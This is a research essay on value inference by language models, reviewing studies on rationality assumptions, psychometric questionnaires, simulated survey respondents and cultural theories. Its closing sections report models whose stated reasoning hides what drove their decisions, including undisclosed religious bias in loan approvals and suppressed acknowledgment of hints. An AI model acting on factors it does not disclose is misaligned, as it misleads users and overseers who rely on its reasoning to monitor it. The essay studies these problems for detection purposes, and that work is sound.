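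Anyone who infers people's wants from their behaviour needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People often agree about each other's motives because they share many of these assumptions, but not all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Knowledge of a culture may therefore help an assistant, since American assumptions could mislead it about why an Indian user did something.

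People's statements about their wants are much better evidence than most of their actions, but speech is also behaviour. Taking "I'm happy at the firm" at face value means assuming the user is sincere and knows their own mind. That assumption is often reasonable, but no set of observations proves it.

An error in the likelihood is also harder to correct with more evidence than an error in the prior. The theory's prior in the earlier example was badly wrong, but enough remarks would have outweighed it. An assistant with a wrong model of behaviour misreads each new piece of evidence in the same direction. If the Osaka user reconsiders every January and puts off the decision again, an assistant that takes each postponement as nine-to-one evidence for wanting to stay will be almost 99% sure after two years. Armstrong and Mindermann note that repeated mistakes of this kind lead to wrong inferences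 when a method treats human error as random. They also cite a warning that a wrong model of what people want can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

### Assuming that people are rational

In one widely used model of behaviour, people choose the option with the highest expected value, meaning the average payoff weighted by probability. Someone offered $40 for certain or a 50% chance of $100 should then take the gamble, because it is worth $50 on average. Many people would take the $40. Economists built a great deal on the assumption of rational choice, but psychologists have since documented systematic departures from it, so it is another contested theory of how people behave.

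Language models in 2024 seemed to rely on the theory that people choose rationally. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five models to predict what people had chosen in 9,831 pairs of gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the option of highest expected value, compared with only 0.48 for people's real choices. Its predictions correlated moderately with the real choices, at 0.61. They came closer to people's real choices when GPT-4o was asked what monkeys would choose, which it predicted would be less rational.

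The assumption appeared mainly when the models reasoned. When GPT-4o answered immediately, its predictions had a correlation of 0.28 with expected value, but their correlation with people's actual choices was also lower, at 0.48. Reasoning improved the model's predictions but also led it to overestimate how much people calculate. Liu and colleagues suggest that models may form a flattering picture of human thought because writers edit mistakes and fallacies out of the texts used for training.

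In a second experiment, the models judged how strongly each of 47 choices between groups of candies suggested that the person liked a particular candy. For example, someone who picks that candy over two others together probably likes it more than someone who had no alternative. GPT-4o's ranking of the choices had a correlation of 0.97 with human observers' ranking and 0.95 with that of a model that assumes rational choice. In a harder version with electric shocks instead of candies, its correlation with the human observers was 0.87.

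Like language models, people treat others as more rational than they are, so it is unclear whether the models got the assumption from economics or from the way people ordinarily explain each other's behavior. This also makes value inference harder to test, because human raters who share the assumption will tend to approve of inferences based on it. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that the model has worked out what the person wants.

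Newer models have shown similar behaviour in a guessing game called the beauty contest. In a common version, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others pick 50 on average, the best choice is about 33. If everyone works this out and picks 33, the best choice is about 22, and perfect reasoners who expect perfect reasoners pick 0. Real players don't reason nearly that far, so a player who overestimates their reasoning picks too low a number and loses. According to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, models made this mistake whether their opponents were first-year students or experienced scientists. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* lists Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash among the models.

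Huang and colleagues used the same game with human players' records, and the best of their more recent models won 17% of the sessions. In a group of six, a random player would win about as often, so this is not necessarily a bad result. The win rate also doesn't show whether the losing guesses were too low.

Most of the other recent evidence concerns what models choose for themselves. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared 20 models with 360 people on risky choices. The choices of leading reasoning models correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of a perfect payoff maximiser, while the correlations for leading conversational models stayed below 0.5. None of the leading models correlated above 0.42 with the people. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) likewise found that letting models reason before answering pushes them towards maximising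 expected value. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) report a more mixed pattern, in which larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers on tasks about preferences but were often rational on tasks about beliefs.

These results don't show how the models predict people will behave. A strong chess player who never leaves the queen undefended can still know that beginners do. Experiments with simulated participants address the question somewhat more directly. In operations management experiments, which involve tasks such as ordering stock, *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found that simulated participants reproduced known human biases but were on average more rational than real ones. Models can also predict average behaviour well. Wang cites work by Ashokkumar and colleagues in which GPT-4 predicted the effects found in 70 American survey experiments.

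Telling a model that people are irrational can cause the opposite error, where it overstates their biases. In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026), GPT models instructed to act in a biased way showed a strong bias in all three decisions tested, including an investment decision in which real participants had shown no significant bias. The instruction seems to have replaced one textbook assumption, that people are rational, with another, that they are biased.

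An assistant could make either mistake with the Osaka user. It could treat ten years at the firm as proof that they want to be there, or it could dismiss a considered decision to stay as status quo bias.

### Are theories worth keeping as priors?

The reasonable argument for letting models use contested theories does not support the strong prior in the worked example. The argument rests on three claims, each at least partly true: every inference needs assumptions, information about groups improves first guesses, and a model without a theory may treat everyone as if they were American.

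Armstrong and Mindermann's proof supports the first claim, but it doesn't favour any particular assumption. A vague prior, centred on the middle of the scale at 3.0 with a spread of 2.0, is also an assumption. After the remark about bridges, it gives an estimate of 3.8, close to the correct 3.75. If the theory had been right about the group, the correct estimate would have been 2.4, and the vague prior's 3.8 would have been far too high. The choice of prior therefore depends on the evidence for the theory's average and spread, and the evidence on variation within countries makes a narrow spread hard to defend.

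Group information helps with first guesses, as it did for the models that Arif and colleagues tested. But a theory is a general claim that may not predict a group's base rate, which is a measured frequency. A survey that asked people in Japan whether children should take over the family firm is a better guide to how many think so than an individualism score built from questions about work. If no survey has asked, averages from similar countries may be a better substitute than a model's own impression, as they were in Wang's experiment.

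A widely shared impression of a country can be inaccurate. Wang cites a 2005 study by Terracciano and colleagues, in which people agreed with each other about national character but their ratings did not match measured average personality traits. A model could learn such an impression and use it to rank some countries correctly. Wang's experiment can't show whether the models had learned survey results or stereotypes, because both could produce the same ranking.

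Good evidence supports the worry about an American default. Besides the results of Arif and colleagues, Wang cites a study by Tao and colleagues that compared five GPT models with values data from 107 countries and territories. When the prompt didn't include a country, the models' answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Adding a country improved the match for most countries and territories, though errors remained.

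Replacing that default with a theory may only change who gets bad advice. Suppose an American default has an average of 4.0 and a spread of 0.5. It puts the Osaka user at 4.0, which is slightly too high. Suppose also that a second user from the same group makes a remark that points to 2, and that the correct estimate is 2.75. The American default gives 3.6, the theory gives 2.0 and the vague prior gives 2.2. The American default is close for the first user but far too high for the second, while the theory is too low for both. The vague prior comes closest for both users because it gives their own remarks the most weight.

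A model could still use a theory as a weak prior for a group's average where nobody has better data. It would need to assume as much variation within the group as surveys usually find, and quickly revise its estimate of the user's values based on what they say. The prior matters most when the user has said almost nothing, which is also when the model is likely to learn most by asking a question.

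## When the same theories are used to test and train models

Researchers often describe a model's values by giving it a psychological questionnaire and scoring the answers with the published formula. Developers can then train the model towards a different score. This becomes circular when the model has already learned the theory behind the questionnaire from its training text. If the theory sorts human values into bad categories, the model may have learned those categories, the questionnaire will score the model on them, and training will reward answers that fit them. None of these steps requires anyone to check whether the theory is right about people, or whether the score predicts the advice the model gives.

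*Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of this kind of testing, treats a construct in a model as a regular pattern in its responses, without making any claim about an inner state. It also raises the problem of construct equivalence, which is whether a personality trait or a value means the same thing in a model as in a person. For example, even if people who say they value loyalty behave differently from those who don't, researchers have to show separately that the same is true of models.

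### Giving Hofstede's questionnaire to a model

Luther and Brown's *The American Ghost in the Machine* shows how such a test works. They put the 24 questions of Hofstede's 2013 questionnaire to eight models, slightly reworded so that every model would answer. Each model completed the questionnaire 50 times with no country named and 50 times for each of six countries, for a total of 8,400 answers per model. To imitate the variety of a human population, they set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to its maximum. They then averaged the answers, applied Hofstede's six formulas and added up the gaps between the results and a country's published scores.

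With no country named, five of the eight models were closest to the United States, while Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 were closest to Iran. There is no obvious reason for an American company's model to match Iranian attitudes to work, so closeness on this measure may not mean much. Naming a country brought seven models closer to the published scores overall but moved Llama 3.1 27% further away.

In their other study, Luther and Brown used 20 rounds instead of 50 and asked how the average person would answer. For three models, both studies report a distance from the United States, where a smaller number means a closer match.

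| Model | 50 rounds | 20 rounds, "average person" |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.1 | 76.3 |
| GPT-5 | 87.1 | 76.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97.1 | 68.5 |

DeepSeek-V3 went from the least American of the three to the most. The change in wording may explain this, since a model's picture of the average person can differ from the answers it gives when asked directly. Chance also plays a part. The individualism formula multiplies four averages by 35, so if a model's answers to each question typically vary by half a point, the score has a random error of about 5 points with 50 rounds and 8 points with 20.

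The constant at the end of each formula causes a less obvious problem. It is harmless when researchers only compare countries with each other, but Luther and Brown chose constants that put the middle of the models' range at 50, then compared the models with published scores that had not been adjusted this way. Suppose a model scores 42 before the constant is added, and all the models' scores run from −30 to 70. The midpoint is 20, so the constant is 30 and the model's final score is 72. Adding another model that scores 130 raises the midpoint to 50, which reduces the constant to zero and the first model's final score to 42. The first model may then look closest to a different country, even though its answers haven't changed.

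The questionnaire also has a poor record with people. Japan's published masculinity score is very high, yet the models scored low on that dimension when answering for Japan, which is some evidence against the idea that they simply reproduce Hofstede's table. However, a model could have learned that Hofstede calls Japan masculine without having learned which four questions produce the score.

### Knowing what a question measures

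Han and colleagues tested that kind of knowledge directly on four other questionnaires, which measure personality, Schwartz's values, moral foundations and "dark" traits such as narcissism. They asked 21 models to identify the construct each item measures, fill in an item's most informative word when it was hidden, say how many points each possible answer scores, and choose answers that would produce a particular score.

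| Task | Guessing | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the construct (F1, where 1 is perfect) | 0.2 with five constructs | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Supply the hidden word (share correct) | – | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Give the points for each answer (average error) | 1.6 to 1.9 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| Hit a requested score (average error) | 1.7 to 2.2 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

Models vary a lot in how closely they match a requested score, and the differences don't simply follow size or reputation. The fairly small Qwen3-14B missed by only 0.15 points, while GPT-4o missed by 0.77 despite its good knowledge of the scoring rules.

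Han and colleagues call all of this contamination, meaning that the models saw the test during training. The hidden-word task is reasonable evidence of that for the best models. Naming the construct is weaker evidence, because a model may be able to do it through reading comprehension alone. Unpublished items written for the same constructs would help separate comprehension from memory.

Whether a model has memorised an item's wording matters less to people using the scores than it first appears, because a model that understands what the item measures can produce whatever profile the situation seems to call for. Han and colleagues told the models which score to aim for, so they did not show that models do this unprompted.

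### Do the scores predict behaviour?

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models' scores on questionnaires about sexism, racism and moral foundations with what the models did in ordinary tasks. The matching tasks were writing reference letters for men and women, recommending neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and advising on everyday dilemmas.

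The questionnaires did fairly well on some of the usual checks. Most models were about as consistent as people when the researchers reworded the items, which suggests that the models weren't relying on memorised sentences. The scores also correlated as theory predicts. Models that scored higher on sexism tended to score higher on racism (0.47), and those that scored higher on fairness tended to score lower on hostile sexism (−0.37). With so few models, though, a correlation has to be close to 0.5 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

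Reversing the order of the answer options caused more inconsistency, though the order should make no difference to someone with a settled opinion. Qwen 2.5 7B kept the same answer on only 19% of the sexism items, and Llama 3.1 8B on 28% of the racism items.

The scores also failed to predict behaviour. The correlations between scores and task results were weak or negative, and negative for both sexism and racism. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but filled its letters for women with words like "warm" and "generous", which can count against a candidate for a senior job. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women or Black people may trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a letter doesn't.

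This result is consistent with the earlier finding by Song and colleagues that questionnaire profiles agreed poorly with the values in models' replies. A moral foundations score helps little in predicting how a model will advise the woman whose nephew burned a flag, and even less in predicting what the model assumes she cares about.

### A survey answered by 37 models

Some researchers use language models in place of survey respondents. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, checked whether the models' answers behave like human data. They started from a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees about organisational change, engagement with work and job performance. They gave 37 models the profiles of 100 of these employees, including age, education, role and employer size but not their survey answers, and asked the models to answer the same 68 questions.

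The simulated respondents were too uniform. A real person's answers typically varied by 1.19 points from one question to another, and a simulated person's by 0.79. Simulated people also differed less from each other, and on many questions their answers had about half the spread of real people's. A simple classifier could tell almost every simulated respondent from a real one.

Their answers fitted together too neatly as well. In the human data, employees with better attitudes to change were more engaged, and more engaged employees rated their performance higher. Researchers measure such a chain by multiplying its two links:

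indirect effect = a × b = 0.42 × 0.39 ≈ 0.16

Here a is the link from attitudes to engagement, and b is the link from engagement to performance after accounting for attitudes. All but one model reproduced the direction of this effect, though their median estimate was 0.42, more than two and a half times the human figure.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė then tried seven other chains that had no detectable indirect effect in the human data. When they pooled the models, four of the seven showed a significant effect. This somewhat overstates the problem, because pooling 37 models gives far more than 263 respondents, and a large sample can make a tiny effect significant. The results for single models, each with 100 respondents or fewer, are a fairer comparison. The median model produced two significant effects out of seven, whereas chance alone would produce about one significant effect in every three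 sets of seven chains.

A researcher who used these respondents to test a theory would therefore tend to find support for it, even where the human data gave none. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted a formula for job performance to each model's simulated answers and applied it to real employees, the typical model's formula predicted performance less accurately than assigning everyone the average. The formulas from four models did as well as one fitted to human data.

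The models did get some things right. Changing a profile from ordinary employee to manager moved their answers by 0.49 human standard deviations on average, close to the real difference of 0.46. Changing the person's gender moved them by only 0.06, and the survey had found no clear gender difference. The best model scored 0.81 on a measure of overall similarity to the human data. That is about the same as a statistical method fitted to 163 other employees (0.82) and not far below the real answers of the same 100 people (0.89). Unlike the statistical method, the model requires only the profiles, not human answers to the same questions.

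Memorised wording doesn't explain these results. Even the best model could reproduce only 4.7% of the Lithuanian items nearly word for word, and models that reproduced more did not generate more human-like data. One model couldn't reproduce the Lithuanian items but started listing questions from an English version of the performance questionnaire. A check for memorised sentences can therefore miss what a model has learned about the theory behind them.

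All of this comes from one small survey, taken during Lithuania's first coronavirus lockdown, and it concerns theories of work rather than theories of national or moral values. It is also unclear why the models' answers were so coherent. The models may have learned from management research that engaged employees perform well, or they may just have given a "hardworking" person high marks for everything.

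### Moral foundations inside models

Looking inside a model seems to avoid the need for questionnaires. Yu and colleagues searched 14 open models for internal counterparts of the five moral foundations and concluded that their results support theories with several foundations over Gray's theory that morality is about harm.

As a model reads a text, it represents the text as a long list of numbers, 4,096 of them in the smallest Llama they used. Yu and colleagues recorded this list at the end of about 200 short stories for each foundation and for breaches of social convention. For care, they then calculated

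direction = average for care stories − average for comparison stories

and did the same for the other foundations. A new text gets a high care score if its own list of numbers lies far along the care direction.

The stories and the test posts were already sorted by the theory's categories. The original stories came from a collection written to illustrate the foundations. Yu and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to write more and to keep the foundations apart, so a story about emotional harm, for example, could not involve authority figures or conflict between groups. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled with the same foundations, keeping only posts with a single, confident label. These choices make the categories more distinct, but they also remove the cases where harm, disloyalty and disrespect occur together, which are the most useful for judging whether the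 foundations are separate.

A direction is also easy to find, and finding one doesn't show that a category is basic to human thought. Two sets of stories about dentists and gardeners would yield one too. How well the directions separate new texts is more useful evidence, and that separation was modest. In the models without post-training, a post about authority typically had a 61% chance of scoring higher than a post about social conventions, and a post about loyalty had a 56% chance, where guessing would give 50%. Even these figures come from the layer of each model where the separation was greatest in the expected direction.

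Separating moral posts from posts about social conventions doesn't count against a harm theory. Gray would also expect betrayal and cruelty, in which people see a victim, to look different from bad table manners. The distances between the foundations are more relevant, and they give mixed support to the list of five. Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of them, although the original theory groups it with care. Sanctity was separate from the other four foundations in 12.

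In 68 of 70 cases, adding a foundation's direction to a model's internal state raised the model's score for that foundation on the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire, and subtracting it lowered the score, roughly in proportion. This is good evidence that the directions affect answers to questions about the same concerns, but it isn't an independent test of the theory's categories, because the questionnaire comes from the same theory.

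Yu and colleagues also tested whether a direction running from authority to care would shift models' answers on Schwartz's values, which come from a different theory. In 76% of cases, it shifted them the way human studies would predict, for example by raising concern for others' welfare and lowering attachment to tradition. It shifted answers on political views as predicted in only four of the 14 models.

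The paper's appendix is more cautious than its conclusion. It warns against treating the distances between foundations as a direct test of how well moral foundations theory explains human morality, and it leaves open how the directions relate to dyadic morality.

A fairer comparison would start with everyday wrongs that nobody had sorted by theory. People would rate each one for wrongness, harm, disgust, disloyalty and unfairness. Researchers would build a direction for harm and one for each of Curry's seven kinds of cooperation, with the same care as the directions for the five foundations. They would then compare how well each set of directions predicts the wrongness ratings of new stories, penalizing sets with more directions because five will usually fit better than one.

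Researchers could run a stronger test by removing a model's harm direction and then asking it to judge the woman who privately cut up a flag. If the model still condemned her, a single harm dimension would explain its judgments poorly. If it no longer did, the separate foundations would look less necessary. Either result would describe what the model learned from human writing, which is at best indirect evidence of how people judge.

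### Training on Schwartz's values

A theory can still help developers describe what they want. Schwartz's list of ten values is short and has clear definitions. It also specifies which values tend to conflict, so a developer can state a trade-off between, say, tradition and self-direction instead of asking vaguely for good values.

In one part of *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried four ways to shift two small models' scores on these values: changing the prompt, asking for reasoning first, fine-tuning on example answers, and training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The table shows how far each method moved some of the scores.

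| Model and value | Prompt | Reasoning | Example answers | Preferred answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, benevolence | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, power | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, tradition | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, benevolence | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, security | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, tradition | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

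Training on example answers moved the scores furthest in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and value. But Zhang and colleagues judged that a prompt, which takes almost no resources, was enough in 13 of the 20. They also report that choosing the least resource-intensive method that was sufficient for each value worked more precisely than training on everything, and didn't damage the models' general abilities. Tradition was the hardest value to change in Qwen, and none of the methods moved it much.

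A large shift in a model's answers may not bring them closer to people's. Zhang and colleagues also placed 106 models and about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents on the ten values. Of the 21 models they examined more closely, 11 gave less varied answers than the people of any country. Most leading models were closest to the rarest of five human types, which made up about a tenth of the respondents and scored high on stimulation, power and self-direction. Post-training usually made a model's answers more uniform, but whether it also brought them closer to people's depended on how the developer had trained the model.

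*Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) reports more encouraging results from prompts alone. The researchers used Schwartz's descriptions of ten values to tell seven models to imagine being a person who greatly values one of them, such as power or tradition. Human answers to Schwartz's questionnaire form a rough circle, with compatible values such as tradition and conformity next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. The models' answers formed a similar circle, with similarity scores of 0.71 to 0.88 out of 1. The match was best when the researchers simulated a population using survey estimates of how many people have each dominant value, and gave the model no value prompt for the 53% who have no dominant value.

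Some of this similarity was almost guaranteed. A model that has just read that it values social status will probably agree with a questionnaire item about status. The results for behaviour are a better test, because Yehudai and colleagues compared them with separate human studies of charity, helping, personality and everyday habits. The links between values and behaviour in the models correlated with the human ones at 0.59 on average. But most of this behaviour consisted of questionnaire answers, and the models may have learned about the human studies in training.

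In another condition, the models got no description of a value, only a Schwartz questionnaire filled in by a model with a value prompt, and the average correlation fell to 0.42. On average, the models did better when given the theory's summary of a person than when they had to work out the person's values from questionnaire answers, which is the skill that matters for value inference.

These results and the finding that scores don't predict behaviour can both be true, because Jung and colleagues compared different models under their normal instructions, while Yehudai and colleagues gave the same model different instructions. A prompt can move both a score and some behaviour in the same direction even if the score poorly predicts which of two models gives fairer advice.

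The danger is greater when developers train on the score itself. Suppose they want a kinder model and reward it for scoring higher on benevolence. The model could learn to give kinder advice, or to answer benevolence questions differently and leave its advice alone. Either would raise the score. Models can hit a requested score, which suggests that changing only the answers would not be difficult. Developers who use a theory to set the target therefore need another kind of test, such as having people judge the model's advice on dilemmas it did not see in training.

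Changing a model's own value profile is also different from teaching it to understand users' values. A model trained to value self-direction might become worse at recognising that a user prefers to follow a family tradition. To teach a model to infer users' values, developers would need examples in which the right answer comes from what a particular person said or chose.

### How simulated answers could return to research

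Simulated respondents could create a loop in which a model trained on published research answers surveys, researchers publish findings based on those answers, and later models learn from the findings. There is evidence for some of these steps. Researchers already use simulated respondents to pilot studies, test question wording and fill gaps in samples that are hard to recruit. The Lithuanian audit also shows that such data can exaggerate a real relationship and produce others that are absent from the human data.

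The rest is conjecture. None of the experiments above followed a simulated result into a published paper and then into another model's training text. If it did happen, the effect on a theory could be noticeable. Suppose a review averages many studies of the link between attitudes and performance, with equal weight for each. Three quarters used people and found the human effect of 0.16, and one quarter used models and found 0.42. The average would be

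0.75 × 0.16 + 0.25 × 0.42 = 0.225

which is about 40% too high. A later model trained on the review might then simulate an even stronger link.

The loop would not necessarily favour every contested theory. If someone had used the models in Luther and Brown's test in place of Japanese respondents, they would have concluded that Japan scores low on masculinity, contradicting Hofstede. Simulated data would be more likely to strengthen whatever patterns the models already tend to produce, whether those came from a theory, a stereotype or earlier simulated data.

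Researchers can avoid much of the risk by using models only to prepare a study and then collecting the answers from people. Publishing the raw answers and labeling the simulated respondents would also help reviewers exclude them. Relying only on detecting simulated answers is less dependable. The classifier in the Lithuanian audit worked very well, but it had real answers to the same questionnaire for comparison, and it couldn't tell real answers from those generated by the statistical method.

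## How to detect reasoning borrowed from a theory

A user in Singapore asks an assistant whether to leave a secure job for a start-up. The assistant advises caution, saying that stability matters a great deal to Singaporeans. That claim could come from an academic theory, the country's popular image or survey results in the training text. If all three support the claim, we can't tell from the reply which one the assistant relied on. The country rankings in Wang's experiment had the same ambiguity.

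In Wang's results, the models ranked countries well on trust in the police, parliament and the legal system, but badly on questions about safety, such as how safe people feel walking home after dark. Wang suggests that models may reproduce what is publicly said about a country rather than what its residents say about themselves. But Wang proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and the direction of the answer scales accounts for two thirds of the variation between questions.

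The advice experiment with Japanese users came closer to separating the sources, because Japan's survey answers and its popular image pointed in opposite directions. But Hofstede's original score for Japan agrees with the popular image, so the experiment could not separate theory from stereotype.

### Questions on which the sources disagree

To separate them, a researcher needs discriminating cases, questions on which the theory, current survey data and popular stereotype predict different answers. A test could go like this:

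1. Choose a country for which the theory has a published score. Before asking any model, write down what the score implies about a concrete choice.
2. Measure the stereotype by asking a sample of people what a typical person from that country would do.
3. Find a recent survey that asked people in the country what they themselves would do, or run one.
4. Keep the questions on which the predictions clearly differ.
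5. Turn them into ordinary requests for advice that mention the country in passing and don't mention culture. Write matching versions with no country and with a country for which the predictions are reversed.
6. Remove the country from the replies, have raters score them, and compare the differences between versions with the predictions.

In the second step, researchers can measure the stereotype instead of guessing at it. Terracciano and colleagues found in their study of national character that even widely shared stereotypes can be wrong. Researchers also have to decide whom to ask, because Americans and Singaporeans may have different ideas of a typical Singaporean, and a model trained mostly on English text may have learned either.

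The versions without a country matter because assistants have habits unrelated to nationality. If an assistant encourages nearly everyone to take the start-up job, we can't infer anything about its picture of Singapore when it encourages a Singaporean to do so.

### Singapore as a worked example

Singapore is a good case because two academic theories conflict about it. It has the lowest uncertainty avoidance score on Hofstede's scale but one of the highest on GLOBE's scale for current practices. Its popular image is of a place with strict rules, such as fines for littering and a ban on selling chewing gum.

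The table shows the most natural predictions for three questions. The popular predictions are guesses that the second step of the test would have to check.

| Question about a user in Singapore | Hofstede | GLOBE practices | Popular image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a new employer have detailed rules for most situations? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Would leaving a secure job for a start-up worry the user? | No | No clear prediction | Yes |
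| Does the user work hard when nothing is urgent? | No | No clear prediction | Yes |

The third question is based on a university textbook from UTA Pressbooks, which reports Hofstede's view that countries with low uncertainty avoidance have an ethic of "work hard only when needed". Hofstede counts Singapore among these countries, but most people don't picture it that way. If an assistant told a foreign manager to expect this ethic from a Singaporean team, it very probably got the idea from Hofstede.

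The test works less well in the other direction. If the assistant tells a new employee to learn the company's rules, the advice fits GLOBE, the popular stereotype and possibly the truth. GLOBE and the stereotype may not be independent. The GLOBE Project's *GLOBE Culture Dimensions, Definitions, and Scale Items* includes the statement "In this society, most people lead highly structured lives with few unexpected events." A manager who agrees with this is describing compatriots, which is close to rating their national character. To separate GLOBE from the stereotype, a researcher would need a country where the two disagree.

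GLOBE's practices scale also describes how things are, not how people want them to be, so even a correct answer to the first question would not show that the user likes detailed rules.

Greece makes a useful comparison because its scores are the reverse of Singapore's. Suppose that newcomers ask how to prepare for their first week at a company, and raters count how often the assistant tells them to expect detailed rules. These invented results show three possible patterns:

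| Location of the company | Pattern A | Pattern B | Pattern C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Singapore | 35% | 70% | 70% |
| Greece | 65% | 35% | 70% |

Pattern A fits Hofstede, and pattern B fits GLOBE or the popular image. In pattern C, the assistant expects more rules whenever someone names a foreign country, so this pattern supports none of these sources. Without Greece, patterns B and C would look identical.

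Researchers have drawn conflicting conclusions from Hofstede's and GLOBE's scales of uncertainty avoidance. UQ Business School describes one study that found the most corrupt countries had the highest uncertainty avoidance on Hofstede's scale, and another that found the opposite on GLOBE's. Alipour (2019), in *The conceptual difference really matters*, compared firms in 44 countries and found that uncertainty avoidance reduced their risk-taking when measured on Hofstede's scale but not on GLOBE's. A model trained on text about uncertainty avoidance may therefore have learned two incompatible sets of claims, and could use different ones for different questions.

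The test also can't show which kind of document a model learned a claim from. Cyborlink's *International Business Etiquette*, a guide for business travellers, presents Singapore's score of 8 on Hofstede's scale as a "fun fact", so an academic theory has entered the kind of text from which people learn stereotypes. If a model learned the claim from such a guide, the test would still correctly trace it to Hofstede.

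### Searching for the theory's words

The easiest method is to search replies for a theory's vocabulary. Kamruzzaman and colleagues read some of their models' explanations and ran topic modelling, which groups texts by the words they share. But everyday words such as "harmony" are weak evidence of Hofstede's influence. The researchers had also prompted the models to stay "in strict accordance with the nature of this identity", which is close to requesting a stereotype.

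A theory's technical terms are better evidence that a model has borrowed from it. Few people would call Singaporeans "low in uncertainty avoidance" without having come across the theory, directly or second-hand. Even so, the model might have chosen its advice for other reasons and added the term as an explanation.

A keyword search will also miss every reply that uses a theory without its vocabulary. "You'll probably be comfortable with the uncertainty" contains no technical term, but it could be based on a country's score on Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance index. A search can find replies worth examining, but finding none is only weak evidence that the model didn't use the theory.

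### Changing the country

Adding, removing or swapping the country in the prompt gives much better evidence of what causes a model's answer, because the researcher controls the difference between prompts. Wang found that simulated respondents' answers matched their real country's averages less well when the prompt gave the wrong country than when it gave none. The models were clearly using the label, though this doesn't show where their associations with it came from.

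Researchers can also check whether a model mentions the factor that changed its answer. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this check for decisions about job applicants, loans and university admissions. One language model suggested factors that might matter and wrote pairs of applications that differed in only one of them. The researchers then tested whether that factor changed the decisions of seven other models, and whether those models cited it in their reasoning.

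Only pairs with different decisions count as evidence. If b pairs change in one direction and c in the other, the test statistic is approximately

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Suppose a researcher sends an assistant 200 requests for career advice, each with and without the sentence "I'm from Singapore". In 30 pairs, adding the sentence changes the advice from "take the job" to "stay", and in 12 it does the reverse. Then z = 18 / √42, or about 2.8, and a difference this large would occur by chance roughly once in 180 tries. That is convincing for a single comparison, but if the researcher had tested 20 countries, the usual correction for multiple comparisons would require a probability below one in 400, and the result would not be significant.

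In the loan experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants. Where the decision changed, it cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses. In one pair of applications, it justified opposite decisions by describing the same debts differently. To test their method, Arcuschin and colleagues told another model to follow particular biases secretly. The method detected 85% of those biases.

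The approach would suit career advice, and Arcuschin and colleagues point out that it could work for open-ended tasks if researchers replaced the yes-or-no decision with another measurement. But it can test only factors that someone thinks of. It also misses cases where a model's reasoning includes a stand-in for the factor, such as "your preference for stability" instead of the user's nationality. In value inference, that stand-in may be the assumption the researcher is looking for.

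A user's country also indicates more than their culture. Singapore has its own job market, labour laws and living costs, so an assistant could have practical reasons to give a Singaporean different advice. One remedy is to have every version of the user live in Toronto and change only where they grew up. This removes most of the practical differences but weakens the theory's prediction, because people who emigrate may not be typical of their country.

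### Reading the stated reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A researcher can rely on this text only if it gives the model's real reasons. The usual way to check is to add a hint to the prompt, such as a suggested answer, and look at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, the reasoning is called faithful if it acknowledges the hint.

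In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hints. The models acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints that had changed their answers, depending on the model. The study builds on an earlier test by Chen and colleagues, which found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. In Young's experiment, the rate also varied with the kind of hint, and models acknowledged hints that appealed to the user's opinion 53.9% of the time.

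A keyword search found acknowledgments in the models' reasoning in about 87.5% of cases, but in their final answers in only 28.6%. Young thinks the models suppress the acknowledgments, but the answers could also just be shorter and so leave more out. Either way, someone who sees only the final answers will miss most of the acknowledgments.

These rates depend on how researchers define an acknowledgment. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the measure itself, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Searching for words can also mislead in the other direction, because a model may mention a hint that didn't influence its reasoning. Young also cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that written reasoning can be useful for monitoring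 even if it doesn't exactly describe what happened inside the model.

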